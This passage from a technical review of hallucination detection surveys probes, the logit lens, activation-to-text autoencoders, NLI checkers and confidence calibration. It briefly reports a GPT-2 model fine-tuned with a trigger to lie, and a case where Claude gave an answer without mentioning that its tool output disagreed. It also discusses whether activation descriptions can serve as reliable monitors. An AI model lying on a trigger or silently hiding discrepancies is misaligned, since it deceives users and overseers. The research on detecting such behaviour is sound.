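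In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers by changing models' activations. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they found the direction between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. They then added or subtracted this direction at the layer where the probe worked best, just before the model began to answer. None of the six strengths they tried, up to three standard deviations either way, corrected any wrong answers in any model.

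Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one token. It is odd that the intervention corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's more than 170 wrong answers, because even random changes might be expected to fix a few. We can't tell from the correction rate alone whether the intervention barely affected the answers or made them incoherent.

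Correcting an answer is also a much harder test than changing whether a model labels a statement true or false. Marks and Tegmark could make Llama 2 label false statements as true by moving the statements' activations along one direction, because the model only had to switch between two labels. To correct a wrong name, the model needs the right one, which differs for every question. Cheang and colleagues argue that the probe's direction mostly shows whether the model is recalling something. If so, moving activations along it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The model may therefore still use the direction for something else, even though moving activations along it failed to correct answers.

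When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activation along a probe's direction, the activation of the following hypothesis moved along the same direction. This suggests that the model uses the direction, at least in part, when it draws inferences from the text.

A detector can rely on information the model doesn't use, as long as that information stays correlated with errors. But the probes in the steering study were mediocre detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.10 higher. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could be used before the model had written anything, though they only indicated how difficult the question was.

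## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, because it applies the model's own output step to earlier layers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. For layer ℓ, it computes:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(h(ℓ)))

Here *h*(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and *W* is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output.

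The last layer is therefore a useful check on the code. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) report in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that an earlier version of their work rescaled the last activation twice, because common software returns it already rescaled. With this mistake, the lens agreed with the model's own top word only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. After they fixed it, agreement was 96% to 100%.

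### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a 32-layer model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. These invented readings come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers:

| Layer | Top word | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "the" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | "Australian" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | "Canberra" | 0.35 | 0.25 |
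| 26 | "Sydney" | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 32 | "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Early layers often give words that seem unrelated to the question, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, while later layers converge on the final answer. The unembedding matrix fits the last layer's format, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently, so the model may have computed something useful by layer 4 even if the word given there is odd.

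The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a translation step for each layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

*A*(ℓ) is a table of learned numbers and *b*(ℓ) is a list of them. Training adjusts both to bring the layer's prediction as close as possible to the final layer's. This requires no labels marking statements as true or false, but a truth detector is harder to build from the result because training rewards matching the final layer even when its prediction is false. If the model is going to answer "Sydney", a good translation of layer 20 also predicts "Sydney".

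The tuned lens's translation doesn't seem to help detect errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on features from each lens to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The tuned lens scored slightly lower than the logit lens in all six pairings of three Llama models with two datasets.

### Evidence that late layers overwrite right answers

In the invented example, the model favours the right answer at layer 20, but later layers replace it with a wrong one. If real models often did this, a detector could flag answers that changed late and might recover the right ones.

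Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found something similar in prompts containing false examples. They gave models up to 40 labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way, with all plants labelled as sports, for instance. Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer when the examples were correct, but rose and then fell when they were false. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

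They then switched off the late layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent on 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

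Only GPT-J improved by much more than the margin of error. In that model, switching off just the late attention heads (the separate units in each attention block) worked about as well as switching off whole layers. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to heads that copy labels from earlier examples. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between false and correct examples by 39%.

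This is good evidence that a model can favour a right answer in its middle layers and still output a wrong one. But the prompts gave the model wrong labels, so it was arguably continuing a pattern correctly. The result provides little evidence about mistakes a model makes when nothing in the prompt misleads it.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) has the same limitation. In its experiment, the logit lens was almost 100% accurate at layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, with or without misleading labels. By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0% with misleading labels, but it had also fallen to 49% in the control condition, which had no misleading labels.

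*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found some overwriting when models counted the characters in a word, even without false examples. The last feed-forward block removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability mass.

DoLa (Chuang et al., 2023) also uses differences between layers, but it changes what the model writes instead of flagging errors. It contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of one earlier layer, as *CHAIR* (2025) describes, and favours words whose probability has risen. Suppose the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.40 to 0.50 between the two layers, and that of "Canberra" from 0.10 to 0.40. The model would normally choose "Sydney", but DoLa chooses "Canberra" because its probability has quadrupled, while that of "Sydney" has grown by only a quarter.

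DoLa is therefore based on the assumption that late layers add facts, which is nearly the opposite of the overwriting theory. Applying it to layers 20 and 32 of the invented example would make "Sydney" even more likely than it is in the model's normal output. Any success it has shows that differences between layers are useful, but not that models compute right answers and then discard them.

### Evidence against overwriting

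In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested the overwriting theory on models that had learned to lie. Nyoma fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger and correctly otherwise. The models could still produce the right answers, but the logit lens recovered them from the middle layers in only 5% to 15% of cases.

Nyoma's explanation is that GPT-2's middle layers do not decode cleanly through the final output step. If so, those layers may have encoded the truth in a form that the plain logit lens could not decode. The experiment did not include the tuned lens, and larger models may behave differently.

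The same lens detected lies much better than it recovered the truth. Nyoma counted how many different words ranked first across the upper layers, and lies produced more of them. On the smaller GPT-2, this count had an AUROC of 0.92 for separating lies from honest answers, and 0.97 for separating lies from the same wrong answers given by a model that had never learned the right ones. But only the lying prompts contained the trigger, which may have caused some of the extra words.

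Many errors also form too early for late layers to cause them. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied 73 recordings where a model answered correctly from the audio but incorrectly from its own written caption. When the model used the caption, the wrong concept typically became dominant 12% of the way through the layers, and in 85% of cases it became dominant before the output layer. The captions had left out the detail needed to answer correctly, so the model often had no correct answer for later layers to overwrite.

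### Where recall breaks down

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the lens to find where a model goes wrong when it recalls a fact. They built on earlier work that divides recall into two steps. First, feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers retrieve many facts about the subject. Then attention in later layers selects the one that answers the question.

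They applied the lens to the output of each feed-forward block at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they assumed that the model had retrieved it and failed to select it. Otherwise, they assumed that the model had not retrieved it:

| Model | Wrong answers | Not retrieved | Retrieved but not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25,478 | 22% | 78% |
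| Pythia 6.9B | 31,110 | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 23,831 | 67% | 33% |

The top 1% is a generous standard, so the figures for Llama 2 and Pythia are weaker evidence than they seem that models often compute the right answer and then lose it. The top 1% includes 320 tokens for Llama 2 and 502 for the other two models. If the right answer's rank were random and independent at each of Llama 2's 32 layers, it would enter the top 1% in at least one layer 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Ranks at neighbouring layers aren't independent, which makes chance successes rarer, but a word can also rank highly just because it fits the topic.

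In selection errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Cheang and colleagues found that activation probes are worst at detecting errors of this kind.

### Why the right word is hard to find

The lens shows which words might come next, and a likely word isn't necessarily one the model treats as true. For example, "Sydney" is a good prediction after "It is a myth that the capital of Australia is". If the model is about to begin its answer with "The", the lens may show mostly "The", even if the model has already computed the rest. *PatchLens* also warns that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top word.

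The logit lens also reads only one token at a time, while many answers take several. "New" could begin New York or New Delhi. Ruscio and Thompson edited the last activation to give the right answer's first token as much support as it typically had in successful answers. In most of their models, this made the right first token rank first in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a method for reading whole phrases, but it needs a list of candidates to rank.

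A fact the model never learned won't appear at any layer except by chance. This limits how much the lens could help with GPT-J's errors. By Yu and colleagues' standard, the model had not retrieved the right answer in two thirds of them.

Even when the right word appears, recognizing it requires knowing the answer. Llama 2 has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the lens produces over a million probabilities for a single position. Keeping only the top ten words at each layer still leaves 320 entries, and for the Australian question these might include Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Someone who knows the answer is Canberra can look for it and report that the model "knew", but anyone else would have no reason to choose it over the other cities.

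Classification avoids much of this difficulty because, unlike open questions, it has only a few possible answers. A developer can use labelled examples to choose a layer, then always take the label that scores highest at that layer.

Ruscio and Thompson used a more careful test for a right answer. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions each about people, books and other subjects. They counted the right answer as readable only if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than each of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. They repeated the test with a version of the tuned lens and with a trained probe, and compared that probe with one trained on random labels.

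A substantial fraction of the models' failures passed this test with all three methods. This is better evidence than a high rank in the whole vocabulary, because any city name might rank highly after a question about a birthplace. But if all nine candidates were equally likely to score highest, the right answer would do so 11% of the time by chance. The test also doesn't require the right answer to score higher than the wrong one the model went on to give, so passing it doesn't show that the model ever preferred the right answer. Like the other tests, it can only be used when the right answer is already known.

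### Measuring entropy instead of reading words

A detector can use the lens without looking for any particular word. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, measure how spread out each layer's predictions are, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two words each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33.

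TriLens calculates this at three places in every layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. A small neural network then learns to tell correct answers from hallucinations using these numbers, 84 of them for a 28-layer model. Yang and colleagues tested TriLens on three models and four question-answering datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94 across the 12 combinations. It beat ICR Probe, a strong earlier detector that tracks how each layer updates the residual stream, in every combination, by an average of 12 AUROC points. It also beat five other detectors in 11 of the 12. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.83 and TriLens 0.81.

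It also transferred well. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.74 for ICR Probe and 0.68 for Azaria and Mitchell's method. Adding DoLa-style differences between layers barely changed its scores.

These are the best results for any detector based on the lens, but entropy measures uncertainty. It depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whether the model gives 0.9 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Canberra" or the reverse. A misconception the model has learned can therefore have the same entropy as a fact.

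The layers that worked best also suggest that TriLens detects something other than truth. On TriviaQA, the most informative single layer for residual-stream entropy was the last or second-to-last in all three models. Entropy at those layers is close to an ordinary measure of the model's confidence. On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, Gemma 2's best layers were its second and third out of 42. The model has done little processing of the text by then, so the signal may come mostly from the wording.

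Wording is a particular concern because the models were reading supplied answers, not generating them, when TriLens scored them. Some of these answers came from HaluEval, where a comparison of the text alone had come close to a perfect score. Yang and colleagues did not include a text-only control.

Liu and colleagues tested similar features on the models' own answers, using the entropy at each layer and the rank and probability of the words the model chose. For six models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.75 and 0.85. The final layer's entropy and the probability it gave to the chosen words mattered most, which again suggests that the classifier relies mainly on the model's uncertainty. But a classifier that used only the earlier layers did better than one that used only the final layer. The middle layers therefore contain information about correctness that the final layer lacks, even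 if most of it concerns how the model arrived at its answer rather than whether the answer is true.

### Translating activations into sentences

Newer methods produce whole sentences about an activation instead of single words. The most prominent is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

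The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two are first trained on summaries written by Claude, then trained together to make the reconstruction more accurate. After training, they recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

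*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. Suppose the first model swapped "Canberra" and "Sydney" in every description, and the second swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead readers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this for any consistent relabelling of the descriptions.

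Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had been reading and found that a substantial share were false. Training did not noticeably reduce this share. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true.

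Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. When the researchers trained three autoencoders with the same method, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The descriptions were still informative overall, since a language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

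Denamganaï tested whether a language model judge could use descriptions of a model's activations to tell a true account of a conversation from similar accounts with one or two altered claims. A gain of 0% means the judge did no better than with descriptions of unrelated conversations, and 100% means it always ranked the true account first. The judge's gain was 12% with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's. It was at most 7% with logit lens output, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation itself.

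A second test examined whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which could not be determined from the conversation. A linear probe detected this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. A probe may therefore be the better tool for a specific question with labelled examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and checking those by other means. In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. At the token where Claude gave its answer, the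 descriptions also referred to deception and incorrectness, so a detector that searched them for such words would have flagged a correct answer.

Few studies have directly tested whether such descriptions can identify a model's factual errors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports one informal attempt with a related method, in which one language model (the oracle) answers questions about another model's activations. Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of which were false. When asked whether Qwen3-8B was confident in each detail, the oracle flagged three, two of which were false. Asking Qwen3-8B itself follow-up questions worked about as well.

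## Checking outputs with natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) needs only text, so unlike activation probes and the logit lens, it can be used on models whose developers keep the internals private.

### Three scores for a pair of texts

An NLI classifier labels a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It is usually a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on a large set of labelled pairs. For MNLI, a common training set, people read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. If the premise is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, "The bridge opened before 1940" is entailed, "The bridge opened in 1950" is a contradiction, and "The bridge cost more than planned" is neutral.

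The classifier outputs one logit for each label, and softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. Logits of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are probabilities for how the two texts relate, so an entailment score of 0.67 does not mean the hypothesis has a 67% chance of being true.

### Comparing an answer with a document

NLI classifiers mostly train on short texts and do poorly when the premise is a whole article. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022, got around this by comparing the sentences of a summary with the sentences of the article one pair at a time and then combining the entailment scores. Many later checkers follow the same outline:

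1. Cut the document into passages and the answer into sentences or smaller claims.
2. Run the classifier on every pair, with the passage as premise and the claim as hypothesis.
3. For each claim, keep the highest entailment score, because one supporting passage is enough.
4. Score the whole answer by its least supported claim.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, writes this as a single formula, where a higher score means a more suspicious answer:

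score = 1 − min over claims [max over passages P(entailment)]

### Comparing an answer with other samples

Often there is no document to check against. For this case, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed comparing the answer with other answers from the same model. They reasoned that a model will keep repeating facts it has learned, while details it makes up will change from one answer to the next. The NLI version of their method has four steps:

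1. Generate the main answer with random sampling turned off.
2. Generate 20 more answers to the same question with sampling turned on.
3. Run the classifier on each sentence of the main answer, using each of the 20 samples as the premise.
4. Average the sentence's contradiction scores over the samples.

The contradiction score leaves out the neutral label:

P(contradiction) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_e) + e^(z_c))

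Here *z_c* and *z_e* are the logits for contradiction and entailment. Leaving out the neutral label matters when a detail appears in the main answer but in none of the samples. If the logits are 5 for neutral and 0 for the other two labels, the formula gives 0.5, which marks the detail as moderately suspicious. The version in *OpenHalDet* keeps all three labels and gives less than 0.01, as if the samples had confirmed the detail. The original formula is probably the better choice here, because Manakul and colleagues found that words missing from most of the samples were a fairly good sign of an error.

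### One answer, two checks

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Sydney, and it gives an answer with three claims. The reference document is accurate. It identifies Canberra as the capital and gives 1932 as the year the Harbour Bridge opened, but it does not mention the Olympics. Three further samples from the chatbot all call Sydney the capital and all mention the 2000 Olympics, but they date the bridge to 1932, 1930 and 1928. The scores are invented:

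| Claim in the answer | True? | Document: entailment / neutral / contradiction | Contradiction with each sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | no | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The Harbour Bridge opened in 1930. | no | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.95 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Sydney hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics. | yes | 0.02 / 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 |

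The document check catches both false claims. The comparison with samples catches the wrong date but misses the wrong capital, because the model repeats that mistake in every sample.

The claim about the Olympics is true, but natural language inference labels it neutral. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small document checkers, counts both neutral and contradicted claims as unsupported, so someone using that label to find falsehoods would get a false alarm here.

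### Entailment, agreement and truth

A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. If the premise is false, as in the travel company's brochure, the hypothesis may be false even though the premise entails it. Checking an output against a document can therefore show that the output is true only if the document is accurate.

There is even less reason to trust the premise when it is another sample from the same model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time. It used NLI to test whether the model's main answer and 15 samples all meant the same thing, counting two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply while the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors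 made up a growing share of the total. Semantic entropy, which uses NLI to group answers by meaning, had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

The low scores follow largely from the definition of the errors, since Tan and colleagues selected ones with no variation and then tested a detector that measures variation. Scores below 0.5 are also unsurprising, because correct answers sometimes vary.

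Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Samples from a second model should therefore reveal many errors that samples from the first would miss. Tan and colleagues ran the answer through a second model and probed its activations instead of sampling from it. Combining that probe with one on the original model raised AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

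### Cutting answers into claims

A single sentence can contain several claims, some true and some false. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary of a television interview states that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. One of the four claims in this sentence is unsupported, because the expert in the interview disagreed about labour but accepted the point about weather. To detect the error, a checker has to combine remarks by two speakers, which it can't do by comparing one sentence at a time.

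Splitting an answer into claims makes each comparison easier but requires many more comparisons. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 claims each. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. Checking more claims also produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 64% of answers with 20 supported claims (1 − 0.95²⁰).

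Claims can also lose their meaning out of context. To build a test set for *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked a language model whether each statement was verifiable as it stood. They discarded about 42% of the statements as unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

Splitting summaries into claims makes some checkers more accurate and others less accurate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared checkers on four sets of summaries with human labels in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting raised the score of AlignScore, a checker trained on several kinds of text comparison, from 58.3% to 65.2%, but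 lowered the score of a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters from 73.5% to 71.2%.

Length causes a further problem for comparisons with samples. *OpenHalDet* truncates the input to its NLI classifier at 512 tokens, so the classifier never receives the end of a long sample, even if that part confirms or contradicts a claim.

### Cues in the hypothesis

People who write false hypotheses on purpose tend to word them differently, for example by using more words like "never" and "nobody". In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for 53% of MNLI pairs, while guessing would have got about a third right. An NLI classifier trained on such data can learn the same shortcut and score a claim partly by its phrasing.

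The builder can test for this by pairing each claim with an unrelated document. The checker should then mark no claim as supported. If its scores still separate the claims that the real document supports from those it doesn't, the scores must depend on something other than the document, such as the claims' wording or facts the checker learned in training.

### Results on errors that models made themselves

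SelfCheckGPT did well in its first test. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and had annotators judge all 1,908 sentences. The NLI version's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences that were false.

They also replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation between the NLI scores and human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.74 to 0.79, even though one paragraph can't have covered every claim.

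GPT-3 made many errors in these passages and often invented details unrelated to the real person. The method has done much worse on newer tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an average AUROC of only 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench across twelve models.

Detectors that check an answer against a document have a similar weakness. Sinha tested one that averages three scores: NLI, the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and the share of words with no close match in the document. Sinha set the detector's threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations. When the hallucinations were created by swapping answers between questions, the detector wrongly flagged none of the faithful answers. On RAGTruth, where models had made the errors in ordinary use, it wrongly flagged 88% of the faithful answers.

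This is a poor result, but catching 95% of errors is a demanding target. If the scores for faithful and hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal width, a false alarm rate of 88% at that target would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. So the detector may have picked up a weak signal. The test included only 65 faithful answers.

Sinha tested NLI separately on HaluEval. At the same target, a single NLI classifier flagged every faithful answer, and a combination of two flagged 57%. When asked whether each answer was faithful, GPT-4o mini flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, but it caught just 67% of the hallucinations. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request, although Sinha calls them real, so the RAGTruth result is better evidence about errors that models make without being asked to.

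*FaithBench* (2024) tested detectors on summaries by ten then-recent language models. True-NLI, an NLI model, had a balanced accuracy of 50.6%, and GPT-4o reached only 56.3%. These figures overstate the problem, because the benchmark uses articles on which detectors, including these two, had often disagreed.

Tamber and colleagues improved on this by showing a judge model nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotations of their errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without the annotations. The method is useful for ranking models on a fixed set of articles, but not for a new document without annotated summaries. It also flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose only fault was adding something true that was missing from the article, compared with 27 of 203 summaries with no fault.

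A checker that catches most unsupported claims can still flag too many supported ones. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a claim verifier caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

### Checkers that have overtaken NLI

Checking claims against a trusted document is still where this approach works best, but specialised checkers and large language models now do it better than plain NLI classifiers. *MiniCheck* compared them on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. Nearly all the claims came from models, with no errors added on purpose:

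| Checker | How it works | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | NLI model, 11 billion parameters | 61.0% |
| FT5-ANLI-L | NLI model, 770 million parameters | 61.4% |
| SummaC-ZS | NLI on pairs of sentences | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | trained on several kinds of text comparison | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | trained on NLI data and synthetic examples | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | prompted, with no special training | 75.3% |

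MiniCheck-FT5 is the same size as the second NLI model and scored 13 points higher, so the gap came from its training data. GPT-4 wrote some of this data. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others with one sentence left out. Some documents therefore supported the claim and others didn't, which makes the claim's wording a much less useful cue to whether it is supported. Checking the whole benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4.

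Later systems have made smaller gains. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored 78.1% on a broad benchmark, slightly above the 77.4% of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, but only 57.5% when trained without the reasoning. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the reasoning model scored 64.7%. MiniCheck scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, which shows that a checker can do well on a broad benchmark and still be useless in a particular field.

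As of November 2026, the best scores on LLM-AggreFact were about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reached this level by combining three commercial models, and a single model, nimble-v4-max, matched it. That is about 18 points above the plain NLI models, but the comparison is approximate because the benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues re-examined 1,749 examples, mostly from LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, every model they compared scored higher, and the larger MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth out of nine. They re-examined only examples where a language model had disagreed with the original label, which may have favoured language models over MiniCheck.

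Current checkers make many mistakes in ordinary use. Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson combined each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 10% of a chatbot's claims were unsupported, only about 40% of the claims such a checker flagged would be unsupported.

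## Using the model's confidence

A confidence score comes from the model that gave the answer, whereas an NLI checker compares the answer with another text. Some scores need almost no extra computation because the model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway. Confidence scores help to find falsehoods only if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong.

### Four measures

The cheapest measure is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens:

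score = (1/N) Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its score is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. Averaging stops long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens, but it can also obscure a single low-probability token. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other 19 tokens in its sentence 0.99, the typical probability is still 0.95. The lowest token probability is therefore a better warning than the mean.

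Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model can be certain about the capital of France and still split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, avoids this problem because the only options are "True" and "False".

An even simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100 and divide that by 100. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage like any other text, so the percentage need not match the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

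Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. They used these steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, P(c), from the probabilities of its answers or simply from their number.
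4. Compute the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

If five of the ten answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and two name Melbourne, the entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten name the same city, the entropy is 0, whether that city is Sydney or Canberra.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, and eight of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but the scores can't show which two answers are wrong. Every right answer has the same score as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

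Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be too high. If five right answers have 99% confidence and five wrong ones have 95%, the AUROC is 1.0, but average confidence is 97% and accuracy is only 50%. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch. It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.01 and 0.95, so the error is 0.48.

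The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The ten answers at 80% have a Brier score of (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives an example of confidence that can be well calibrated but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a dataset about humour in edited news headlines, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.329. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to observed accuracy, cut the error to 0.031, but the Brier score improved only from 0.337 to 0.235. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would score at most 0.25, so the recalibrated confidence beat that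 constant by at most 0.015.

A rising curve also keeps the answers in the same order, so this kind of recalibration can't improve AUROC. It does make the percentages easier to interpret. However, *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another way to recalibrate models after training, warns that better calibration may increase trust in answers that can still be wrong.

### How training changes calibration

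Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied base models, which have only learned to predict text and have had no further training as chat assistants. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even on TruthfulQA, when the prompt listed lettered options. The results depended heavily on the format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

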